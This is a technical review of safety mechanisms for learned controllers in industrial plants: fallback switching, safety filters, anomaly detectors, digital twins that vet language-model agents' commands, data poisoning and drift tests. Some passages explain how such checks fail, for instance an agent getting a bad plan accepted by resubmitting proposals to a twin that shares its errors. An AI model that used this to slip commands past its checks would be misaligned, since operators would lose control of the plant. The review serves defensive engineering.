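The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm, which falls over if control stops. A small neural network balanced it with a new command every 4 milliseconds, while the monitor checked the pendulum every 2 milliseconds. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback could certainly recover. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum,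 and the network then resumed control.

The slowest of 10,000 measured responses from the network took 3.976 milliseconds, which left only 0.024 milliseconds to spare. The monitor also treated a missing response as a reason to switch. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require checking the predicted next state instead of the current one. They didn't do this because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and checking the current state never caused a problem in their experiments. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works, but it isn't enough to establish a failure rate.

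The second machine was a rover that used a laser scanner to drive along a corridor. As obstacles came closer, the safety software limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The speed limits slowed the rover when it came too close to the walls, and it finished the course without an emergency stop. The researchers had kept the safety zones at its sides small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

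### Safety filters

Simplex either accepts the learned controller or replaces it. A safety filter instead changes each proposed command as little as possible. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe several kinds. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive when the equipment is within its limits and zero at the edge. For the vessel this can be the distance to the trip temperature, b = 95 − T. The filter then requires that

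dT/dt ≤ γ(95 − T)

where dT/dt is the heating rate and γ sets how early the filter intervenes. The closer the liquid is to 95 °C, the more slowly it may warm, and at 95 °C it may not warm at all. Since full power gives 0.2 °C per second, the filter sends the heater the smaller of the proposed power and 500γ(95 − T) per cent.

| Temperature | Highest power, γ = 0.02 per second | Highest power, γ = 0.01 per second |
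|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100% | 75% |
| 85 °C | 100% | 50% |
| 90 °C | 50% | 25% |
| 94 °C | 10% | 5% |

Either setting would keep the liquid below 95 °C if the heater responded at once, but the real heater responds late. Suppose each reading is 30 seconds old by the time the resulting power reaches the liquid, and the learned controller always commands full power. With γ = 0.02, the filter starts to reduce the power at 85 °C, but the liquid reaches 91 °C before the reduction takes effect. From then on, the heater always delivers the power that was right for the cooler liquid of 30 seconds earlier. The liquid passes 95 °C and would peak near 96 °C if the trip didn't act. The vessel's actual lag varies between 20 and 30 seconds, which lowers the peak to about 95.4 °C, still high enough to activate the trip.

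With γ = 0.01, the filter starts to act at 75 °C, and the liquid approaches 95 °C without passing it. In this simple model, the temperature overshoots once γ multiplied by the delay exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. That value is 0.6 for the first setting and 0.3 for the second. How much time the cautious setting adds depends on what is being made. Ignoring the delay, warming a batch from 60 to 80 °C takes 104 seconds instead of 100, while warming it further from 80 to 90 °C takes 110 seconds instead of 60.

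A better remedy is to apply the filter to the temperature the liquid will have when the new command takes effect, as Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) do in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*. If the liquid is at 89 °C and the last two commands were for full power, it will reach 93 °C whatever the filter does next. With γ = 0.02, the filter then allows 20% power, and the liquid stays below 95 °C.

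The prediction has to be good, though. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a filter cannot change commands already sent, so its guarantee requires the equipment to stay safe throughout the initial delay. After that, small prediction errors do no harm, and larger ones can push the equipment past its limit by a bounded amount. In a simulation in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025), the filter was not given the exact delay, but the simulated object stayed within its position and speed limits as long as the filter predicted further ahead than the delay.

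Filters can have side effects even when they work. If the vessel's controller keeps commanding full power, the filter will hold the liquid just below 95 °C indefinitely. This doesn't activate the trip, but it may ruin the product. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and cycles in which the equipment repeats the same movement forever. Engineers should therefore count how often the filter intervenes, and switch to the fallback if it keeps intervening for more than a few minutes.

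A filter has also worked on a real car. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a human driver raced around an oval track while the filter corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees). It slowed the car before a bend that the driver would have missed, and the car stayed on the track. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds. Part of the filter was learned from simulated trajectories at the edge of safety, so on a factory vehicle it would need the same scrutiny as the controller it corrects.

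The alternative to a filter is to penalise dangerous actions in training and trust the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports far fewer temperature violations with a cooling controller that first learned by imitation, and whose actions were then corrected, than with one that relied on penalties. The review adds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

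### Checking that a safe continuation exists

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a predictive safety filter, which looks further ahead. At each step, the software searches for a sequence of commands that starts with the learned component's command, stays within every limit, and ends in a state that a simple controller can maintain indefinitely. If it finds such a sequence, the learned component's command goes through unchanged. If not, the software makes the smallest change to that command that allows a safe sequence.

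At the vessel, the safe continuation is to switch the heater off. Each command at full power adds 2 °C, so a proposed command is acceptable if

T + 2(p₁ + p₂ + p) < 95

where p₁ and p₂ are the last two commands and p is the proposed one, all as fractions of full power. At 90 °C, after two commands for full power, the filter would allow just under half power. At 90 °C after two commands for no power, it would allow full power, because the liquid could reach only 92 °C. The Simplex rule of 89 °C is what this formula gives when all three commands are for full power. The predictive filter is less restrictive because it uses what the PLC already knows about recent commands.

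For the vessel, this is one line of arithmetic. For equipment with many interacting parts, the software has to solve an optimisation problem in time at every step. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation, called model predictive shielding, which simulates a single fixed fallback instead of searching for the best one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks during operation so that engineers needn't prove the fallback safe in advance. The fallback can therefore be a second neural network. In their simulated case study, such controllers kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

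All these methods rely on a model to show that a safe continuation exists, so they can fail if the model is wrong. For example, if the liquid starts to produce its own heat, switching the heater off no longer stops the warming, and the vessel needs a fallback that also turns on the cooling.

### What triggers the switch

The simplest trigger is a limit on a measured quantity, such as 87 °C at the vessel, which can be applied without knowing why the temperature is high. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators set such thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and that their safety procedures include how to bypass or replace the AI.

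The PLC can detect a late command just as easily by attaching a time to each command and treating any command more than 10 seconds old as missing. If it waited one extra cycle in case the command was late, the liquid could warm by another 2 °C, and the switching temperature would have to fall from 87 to 85 °C.

Limits are useless if the monitor's only thermometer has slipped out of the liquid. A second thermometer exposes the fault, but engineers have to choose how much disagreement to accept. Suppose each thermometer has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The PLC compares the readings 8,640 times a day, so a threshold of 1 °C would give about 160 false alarms a day, while 2 °C would give one about every seven weeks. The switching temperature includes a 2 °C allowance partly because smaller errors could go unnoticed. Comparing two thermometers doesn't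 show which is wrong, so the fallback should use the higher reading until a technician has checked both.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller can meet a situation unlike its training while the temperature is still normal, and a temperature limit won't detect this. Anomaly detectors can help by scoring how unusual each new observation is. Some use only the sensor readings. Others predict the next reading from the current one and the latest command, and raise an alarm when the actual reading is far from the prediction.

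Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, with nine kinds of fault. They set each alarm threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps, then measured how many normal steps it also flagged. The best detector on average flagged 38% of them. The results varied greatly by fault:

| Fault | Normal steps flagged by the best detector for that fault |
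|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0% |
| Changed dynamics | 17% |
| Gradual drift | 49% |
| Stuck actuator | 51% |
| Delayed readings | 85% |

The same researchers reported better results four months later, although the two studies aren't directly comparable because the main results of the second cover only four kinds of fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag and colleagues, November 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. The researchers' new detector flagged 12.8% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 5% of normal steps and took an average of 11 steps to raise the first alarm after a fault began. In additional tests, delayed readings remained difficult to detect in two of the environments. At the vessel, checking the timestamp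 on each reading would reveal delays far more reliably than a neural network would.

Error rates like these would be hard to tolerate at the vessel. With 8,640 decisions a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means 432 false alarms. If one decision in a thousand were made under unfamiliar conditions, the more sensitive setting would catch about eight of them a day and raise 1,100 false alarms. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with true positives in this way. The delay is a greater problem, because eleven steps at the vessel take 110 seconds, and full power would warm the liquid by 22 °C in that time.

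Detectors also make many errors on other kinds of data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a space launcher fault detector that missed about 30% of faulty runs and had a false-positive rate of 3% on one test set and 6% on another. Stricter thresholds reduced the false alarms but made the detector miss more faults. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tests detectors on images. In one hard case, the detectors had to tell rye flakes from the almond products a classifier had been trained on, and the best one had a false-positive rate of 93.4%.

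An unfamiliar-input alarm is therefore better used as an early warning. It is a poor reason, on its own, to stop a process, and the absence of an alarm is a poor reason to relax any other limit. At the vessel, the alarm could cap the heater at half power until the reading looked normal again. This would halve the rate of warming during a real problem and cause little disruption during a false alarm.

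### Handing control over and back

When the fallback takes over, a sudden change of command can disturb the process or wear out a valve. An ordinary controller that has been idle may also have built up a large correction for an error it couldn't influence. To avoid both problems, engineers let the fallback follow the commands in use, so it starts from the current heater power.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a learned controller for hotel cooling. Each valve may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last command carried out, regardless of its source. The system had run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, so its handovers have not yet been tried in a live building.

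Copying that limit to the vessel would be a mistake, because the vessel needs a limit only on how quickly the power can rise, not on how quickly it can fall. If the fallback took over at 89 °C with the heater at full power and could cut the power by only 10 points per decision, the liquid would be heading for 102 °C and the trip would have to act.

If the fallback takes over at 87 °C and returns control to the learned component at 86.9 °C, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. The usual solution is a wider gap between the two thresholds. Nesti and colleagues switched away from the pendulum's network when the index reached 1, but returned control only when it fell below 0.1. The hotel system can promote a learned controller to active control after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and demotes it when the measured rate reaches 60%. Such rates may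 be tolerable where a violation means a stuffy room, but they would be far too high for a chemical reactor.

The learned controller might regain control of the vessel once the liquid has stayed below 82 °C for five minutes without an alarm. With this waiting time, each false alarm keeps the learned controller out for longer. If 5% of decisions set off an independent false alarm, and each one restarted the five minutes, the learned controller would control the vessel only about a fifth of the time. In practice, alarms tend to come in clusters, which would reduce the loss, but the detector and the return rule still have to be designed together.

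If the learned controller itself is the problem, a gap between thresholds only slows the cycle, and the controller will overheat the liquid again after every return to control. A sensible rule allows one or two automatic returns per shift and then requires a person to find the cause. The rover's software already required an operator to acknowledge an emergency stop before the network could drive again.

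The learned controller also needs an accurate record of what happened while the fallback was in control. If the vessel's controller stores the last two commands it proposed instead of those the fallback carried out, it will incorrectly estimate how much heat is still on the way when it resumes control.

### The human operator as fallback

Many plants name the operator as the final fallback for the learned controller. Whether this is realistic depends first on how much time the operator has. If an alarm sounds at 85 °C with the vessel's heater at full power, the liquid reaches 95 °C in 50 seconds. A command needs 20 seconds to take effect, which leaves the operator 30 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators of slow processes, such as the ENEOS column, have more time.

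The operator may also be dealing with other alarms. The British safety regulator found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, gives one alarm every ten minutes as the highest acceptable average in normal operation. The vessel's detector alone would produce three times that rate, with 432 false alarms a day, or one every 200 seconds.

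The third difficulty is lack of practice. An operator who takes over only in emergencies gets little experience of normal control and meets the process at its most difficult. The best evidence on lost skills comes from aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds in a control room, operators will remember how to switch off a heater but may be slow to realise that the thermometer is wrong.

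Neither the refinery nor the cockpit involved a learned controller. Such a controller could make diagnosis harder still, because its commands may be unfamiliar even when they are correct. Plants can test this by timing operators in a simulator as they take over from the learned controller during a sensor fault, with a realistic number of other alarms. They can also schedule regular shifts without the learned controller, which keeps operators in practice and shows whether the fallback controller still works after months without use.

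The first response for fast equipment such as the vessel therefore has to be automatic. People are better placed to investigate why the switch happened and decide whether to return control to the learned controller, because the fallback has given them time.

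## Can the twin check commands before they reach the equipment?

The predictive safety filter described above needs only one line of arithmetic for the heated vessel. For equipment with many interacting parts, a twin can filter commands by simulating them, whether they come from a learned controller, a planning program or a language-model agent. Software copies the plant's current state into the twin and simulates the effect of the proposed command. A fixed rule then accepts the command, alters it or rejects it. After a rejection, the equipment keeps its previous setting or stays under the fallback controller.

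After a third full-power command in a row, the vessel will warm by another 6 °C, so the rule accepts that command if the vessel is at 86 °C and reduces it if the vessel is at 90 °C.

### How long the check may take, and how far ahead it should look

The plant keeps changing while the simulation runs. With the heater at full power, the vessel warms by 0.2 °C during a one-second check and by 2 °C during a ten-second check, which also takes up the whole interval between decisions. A forecast that starts from the last reading will be too low by the amount the vessel warms during the check, so the simulation should start from the state expected when the check ends.

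A forecast also has to run longer than the plant's delays. A 10-second simulation can't show the effect of the command proposed for the vessel, which takes 20 seconds to act. If the simulation switches the heater off after that command, 30 seconds are enough, because nothing warms the liquid later. If it continues with the commands the controller would choose next, it has to run until the temperature stops rising.

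Looking much further ahead takes more computing and lets errors accumulate. In the earlier example, an error of 0.05 °C per step grew to 3 °C in ten minutes, so a rule that looked ten minutes ahead would have to reject any forecast above 92 °C. But a short forecast can miss the effects of a slow fault. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses a simulated chemical plant in which a failed feed pump stops production after 71 minutes if nobody acts, but the twin looks only 30 minutes ahead. Its rule therefore also checks whether the plant returns to normal within those 30 minutes.

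### BALLAST: a physical check on a network defence

Devices on industrial networks tend to keep fixed addresses, which gives an intruder time to find the important ones. "Moving target defence" changes the addresses repeatedly. But a change can delay or lose a command, and if a valve is moving at that moment, it may stay in the wrong position for a full control cycle. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates the physical effect of each address change before making it.

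A reinforcement-learning agent chooses when to change addresses, at intervals of two to ten minutes, and how to shuffle them. The twin is a neural network trained on five days of plant records, with a penalty for forecasts that violate conservation of mass. It predicts tank levels and acidity over the next ten seconds. A rule called the shield widens each forecast by two margins: a tenth of the width of the permitted range, and the twin's 99th-percentile forecast error. The addresses stay the same if the widened forecast crosses an alarm limit or the change would take more than 50 milliseconds to install. After a change, the old addresses keep working briefly so that messages in transit can arrive.

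The 50 milliseconds are a tenth of the PLC's 500-millisecond cycle. On a workstation, the path from forecast to new address took 21.9 milliseconds on average. The 99th-percentile times of all the steps add up to 37.1 milliseconds.

The test plant was a simulation of SWaT, a research water-treatment plant. The simulator calculates flows and chemistry from equipment data and shares no parameters with the twin, so the twin was not tested against a copy of itself. The team ran the simulation 50 times, for 30 minutes each. They counted a violation when a tank level or the acidity was outside its alarm limits in two consecutive one-second readings.

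| Defence | Violations in 50 runs | Intruder's probes that reached a device | Lost messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 0 | 99.5% | 0% |
| RL-MTD, an earlier learned defence without a twin | 5 | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| BALLAST without the shield | 8 | Not reported | 7.2% |
| BALLAST | 0 | 14.8% | 0.08% |

The shield blocked about one change in ten, which made the intruder's work slightly easier than under RL-MTD. Removing only the shield raised the violations from none to eight, which is good evidence that the shield made the simulated plant safer. The comparison with RL-MTD is weaker evidence, because BALLAST also had the gentler handover of addresses and because a difference of five runs in 50 could be chance (p = 0.056). The 50 runs without a violation cover only 25 hours of operation, so by the formula for test time they support a rate below about one violation in eight hours.

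The experiment doesn't establish that the forecast was necessary. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while a tank takes minutes to respond. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether the plant is currently near its set point might work about as well, but they did not test this. They also used no physical PLCs or industrial switches. Some commercial switches confirm a new address rule up to 400 milliseconds before it takes effect, so a 50-millisecond estimate would be wrong on such hardware.

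### Why language-model agents made the scheme popular

An agent built on a language model can read alarms and plant documents and propose a response to a fault without a large set of training examples for that task. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent can explain its reasons to operators, and that engineers can extend it by adding plant information instead of redesigning a controller. But its proposals can be plausible and wrong, and nobody can list every possible proposal in advance. Simulating a proposal predicts the temperatures and levels it would produce, which can be checked against a fixed rule.

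*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes using a digital twin to check an agent's commands before they reach the plant's equipment. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) runs the twin inside the control loop and returns rejected proposals to the agent. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), the agent runs repeated simulations to find good settings, which also lets people with less expertise use the twin. Official guidance still advises against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

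Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on simulated equipment with known faults. On a module that mixes liquids, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals, 60 and 51 out of 60, appear to include ten fault-free runs each.) On a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, mostly because it kept making proposals that failed the simulation until it ran out of attempts. The check blocked those proposals but couldn't generate a correct one, so a simple fallback took over. Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average.

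Vyas and Mercangöz compared the twin with other checks in 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant when there was no agent. The fixed rules in the table, which involve no simulation, require the agent to cite genuine plant data, name the hazard, stay within its authority and follow the operating procedure. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for judging proposals in this way.

| Check | Stops: GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | Seconds per decision | Stops: GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | Stops: Llama 3.2 3B, decisions only at new events |
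|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 | 29 | 6 | 15 |
| Twin | 5 | 167 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 42 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and twin | 6 | 143 | 7 | 9 |

Each figure comes from one run per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The twin did no better than the rules, even though it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and the plant's clock stopped during each decision. A failed reflux pump would stop this plant in about seven minutes, and if the clock kept running, as it would in a real plant, 167 seconds would use up 40% of that time. The twin did help where an action had effects elsewhere in the plant. In one scenario, an unchecked agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum, and production stopped 23 minutes earlier than if the agent had done nothing. With the twin's check, the system reduced throughput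 instead and kept the plant running.

Fixed rules are also easier to run on real equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent on an industrial air-drying system. Fixed code checks every command to see whether the agent may change that setting, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently intervened.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tested a small language model that controlled storage and renewable generation on a simulated rural power grid, using figures from a learned forecaster and a learned estimator. The researchers inserted errors into all three agents. Over 16 test days, 0.07% of voltages left their permitted band without a check, and 0.0002% did with a twin check and automatic correction. A safety filter on every action prevented all violations but wasted 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 32 with the twin check. The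 GridAnchor method, which compares the agents' figures with measurements and grid physics, also prevented all violations and wasted 33 megawatt-hours.

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body with more than 200 members, has published a manifesto in favour of the scheme. *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, by van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, argues that an agent should propose actions, a separate layer should validate them, and "only validated actions execute". It also calls for human override, complete records of decisions and a gradual increase in autonomy. The lead author works for XMPro, a software vendor, and a disclaimer describes the opinions as the authors' own. The manifesto reports no failure rates. It calls an agent with direct authority to act "a single point of failure", but a twin is also one if it is the only check between the agent and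 the plant.

### When controller and checker share an error

If the twin that trained a controller also checks its commands, the check will approve the very commands that the twin's errors produced.

Suppose the vessel's twin models a clean heating element with a delay of 20 seconds, but mineral scale has lengthened the real delay to 40 seconds. A product has to reach 92 °C. The controller learned in the twin to stop commanding full power at 88 °C, because the heat already on its way adds the last 4 °C. At 86 °C it therefore commands full power once more. The twin forecasts a peak of 92 °C, and the rule accepts the command. On the real vessel, four earlier commands are still on their way instead of two, so the liquid heads for 96 °C and the trip acts. The check missed the error because it relied on the same 20-second delay as the controller.

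The check is much less valuable when an error in the twin causes bad commands, because the check relies on the same twin and misses them. Suppose one command in 100 is bad and the check misses one bad command in 100. If the two failures are independent, one bad command gets through for every 10,000 commands sent. If half the bad commands come from an error in the twin, the check misses all of those, and about one bad command gets through for every 200 sent.

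A language-model agent that never trained in the twin shares fewer of the twin's errors, but it can still find them by submitting repeated proposals. Vyas and Mercangöz allow four proposals per decision. If a check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each bad plan, independent of the others, an agent that submits four bad plans has a 19% chance of getting one accepted.

BALLAST gives a rough idea of how an outdated twin affects the number of violations. When the twin's pump was 10% less efficient than the simulated one, there was one violation in 50 runs. With several mismatches combined there were five, as many as RL-MTD had without a twin.

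One option is to check commands with a separately built model, which works if its errors differ from the first model's. Separate programming doesn't guarantee that, because another team working from the heater's data sheet would also assume 20 seconds. In the grid study, a check using five separately trained forecasters caught only 19% of the original forecaster's natural errors in load, because all had learned from the same data. A second model of the vessel would need its own measurements, preferably from an old heater.

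Conservative bounds are more dependable if they are wide enough. A rule that allows for any delay from 20 to 40 seconds will reject the command at 86 °C. It will also make the controller leave full power by 85 °C when the element is clean, and it will still fail if the delay reaches 60 seconds. Choosing the width requires care. Bahi and Masrur first set a voltage margin using accurate estimates, but it covered only 33% of the errors when the system was correcting commands. A margin almost four times as large, calibrated on such corrections, covered 96% on the test days.

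Direct measurement addresses the cause of the error, which is that the twin models a clean heating element while the real one is scaled. When the heater starts from cold, the twin predicts warming after 20 seconds, but the real element takes 40. By then the forecast is 4 °C too high, and any working thermometer will show the difference long before the liquid reaches 86 °C. As in validation, engineers have to use a free-running forecast made before the heater started, because updating the twin with every new reading soon hides the error.

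The independent trip does not use a model. Even if the controller never cut the power, the trip would do so at 95 °C, and 40 seconds of remaining heat would raise the liquid to 103 °C, below the damage temperature of 110 °C. The twin's check can make such trips rarer, but it shouldn't be a reason to accept a less reliable trip.

### Stale and falsified data

Even a perfect twin will forecast wrongly if it starts from a wrong reading. If a network fault freezes the vessel's reading at 84 °C for 30 seconds at full power, the liquid will have reached 90 °C by the end of that time. The twin will then forecast a peak of 90 °C for another full-power command, when the true peak would be 96 °C. Time stamps reveal this fault as well as late commands, and the rule should reject every increase in power until fresh data arrive.

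Old data with a new time stamp are harder to catch because they are consistent with one another. Bahi and Masrur found that GridAnchor missed most of these replayed messages. Recalculating the figures from current measurements with separate models detected them far better. The simpler twin check in the same study used the forecaster's figures as its own input, so it could not detect a wrong forecast. This did little harm in the study, where only 3 of 257 episodes of errors in forecasts and estimates led to an unsafe action.

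An attacker can also corrupt the twin itself. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues falsified 10% of the records used to retrain their twin, which then approved an unsafe change in 78.5% of trials. Two cross-checks reduced this to 12.1%. Both compare the change in a tank's volume with the flow through its valve and pump. If the twin and sensors agree but the volume change doesn't match the flow, someone has probably falsified the readings. If the volume change matches the flow but the twin suddenly diverges from the sensors, the fault is in the twin.

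The equivalent check at the vessel compares the rise in temperature with the heat supplied. An attacker who alters both the readings and the record of commands can pass this check too. The trip still works, provided its thermometer and wiring have no connection to the network.

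## How are drift and model updates handled once the system is running?

If mineral scale doubles the heater's delay, the vessel's controller and its twin become wrong at the same time. Scale builds up over months, so engineers have time to find it, provided they measure something it affects. They then have to decide whether to clean the heater or change the models.

### Why a working model goes out of date

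Equipment wears and fouls, and sensors age. The vessel's thermometer might read 0.1 °C lower each month, or a new supplier's liquid might need less heat per degree. Working practices can also change. If the night shift starts half-filling the vessel, full power will warm the liquid by about 0.4 °C per second, and the heat already on its way will add 8 °C instead of 4.

Chen and colleagues note that drift can be gradual, sudden or recurring, and one plant can have all three. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes factories that make car parts from polymers. Each delivery of polymer can differ in viscosity, filler and moisture, while the air in the building changes with the seasons. Heaters and dies wear slowly, then change abruptly when someone replaces them. Maintenance can therefore cause drift as well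 as correct it. For example, a controller that had adapted to the vessel's 40-second delay would cut full power 4 °C too early on the day after cleaning.

In covariate shift, only the operating conditions change. If the owner starts making a product at 90 °C, the physics stays the same, but the twin has to work in a range where engineers have tested it less. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, so the same command has a different effect. Scale on the heater, for example, makes a twin inaccurate even in conditions where it used to be accurate.

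### The controller changes its own data

A learned controller also affects the records that engineers later use to judge and retrain it. If the vessel's insulation fails, the controller adds power to keep the liquid at 80 °C, so the temperature record looks normal and the fault shows only in the heater's power. If the fallback takes over at 87 °C, the log also doesn't show what the learned controller would have done next.

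Retraining can make this worse, because records from a well-controlled plant cover few conditions. A twin retrained only on recent records may lose what the old one had learned from test runs at higher temperatures. The next controller would then train in a twin that is least accurate at those temperatures, where mistakes are most dangerous. Engineers can limit this loss by keeping the old test runs in every training set.

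*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes three errors that arise in turn. A model trained on records of a controlled plant can learn patterns produced by the old controller as if they were the plant's own behaviour. The new controller's actions then take the plant into states that were rare in those records. If the model keeps learning, it also lags behind the changing plant. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) warns that a controller's performance in training may poorly predict its performance once deployed.

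Data from the controlled plant can also be used to correct a model. In *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026), a neural network estimated the velocity of a simulated fluid from wall sensors, and a controller acted on its estimates. The network was accurate on recorded data, but the combined system was unstable. The researchers first constrained the network's output to stabilise the system, then retrained the network on records of the flow made while the controller was using its estimates. After two rounds, it performed only marginally worse than the standard method.

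### The cumulative-sum test

Engineers usually look for drift in the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. One large residual may be noise, but many small ones in the same direction suggest that something has changed. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the latest residual divided by its normal standard deviation, and k is an allowance for noise. The test raises an alarm when the sum C exceeds the threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of yₜ reversed, detects shifts in the other direction.

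*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting k to half the shift that engineers want to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is ½, and the chapter uses h = 5. Suppose the vessel's residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. While the twin's predictions are right, yₜ averages zero, and subtracting k keeps returning the sum to zero. If the liquid starts to run 0.5 °C hotter than predicted, yₜ averages 1, and the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading. It passes 5 after an average of 10.4 readings, compared with 44 for an alarm on any residual beyond three standard deviations.

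Without drift, the same setting gives a false alarm about every 465 readings. At one reading every 10 seconds, that is 18 to 19 false alarms a day. The table adds other settings from the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), all for independent readings.

| Test, with k = ½ | Average time to catch a shift of one standard deviation | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, h = 4 | 84 seconds | 28 minutes |
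| Single readings, h = 5 | 104 seconds | 78 minutes |
| Single readings, h = 6 | 124 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Averages of four readings, h = 5 | 160 seconds | 5.2 hours |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 nearly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by only 20 seconds. Averaging four readings halves the noise, so the same shift equals two standard deviations, but the test then gets a new value only every 40 seconds. None of these settings detects a shift fast enough to protect the vessel, so the test is useful for planning maintenance and retraining, while the fallback and the trip handle overheating.

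Successive readings are correlated, though, so the sum will pass the threshold by chance more often than the table suggests. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods* (Chin and Apley, 2008) surveys the usual remedy, which is to predict each value from the previous ones and test only the prediction error. This restores the false-alarm rate if the prediction model is right, but it removes much of the evidence of a lasting shift. In the paper's simulations of one such test, set to give a false alarm every 500 samples, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations took about 5 samples to catch when the data were independent and about 130 when 90% of each disturbance carried over to the next sample.

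*OpenTwin* (2026), which describes a twin of a mobile phone network, uses a test designed for constant checking. The test's statistic accumulates evidence against the twin. If nothing has changed and the statistical assumptions hold, the chance that the statistic ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%, however often the software checks it. This guarantee usually makes detection slower.

For slow drift, choosing a more informative measurement works better than refining the test. One such measurement is the heater's delay, which the PLC can measure each time a batch warms up. With twelve batches a day, the standard test on those measurements would catch a shift of one standard deviation in less than a day and give a false alarm about every 39 days. Readings from separate batches are also much closer to independent.

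A drift alarm doesn't show its cause. If a sensor is at fault, retraining would stop the alarm by fitting the twin to the faulty readings, so a technician should check the sensors before anyone retrains a model.

### NAMAC: comparing a reactor with its forecast

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) designed the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) to advise the operators of advanced nuclear reactors. The system checks its advice by comparing the expected outcome with what happened. Their paper, *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, reports tests on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an American reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

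One neural network uses three sodium temperatures to estimate the highest temperature in the fuel, which no sensor measures. Another predicts the peak that each possible pump setting would produce. NAMAC recommends the setting with the largest margin below 685 °C, or an emergency shutdown if no setting is acceptable. After the operators act, a "discrepancy checker" compares the predicted fuel temperature with the latest estimate. If the two differ by more than a set limit, it recommends a shutdown.

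In the main test, one of the reactor's two main pumps slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150% of its normal speed. The fuel temperature peaked at 655.5 °C, compared with 698.8 °C when nobody acted. NAMAC had predicted 664.1 °C, about 9 °C too high, which is an error on the safe side. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers assumed perfect sensors and immediate knowledge of the fault, and they paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated.

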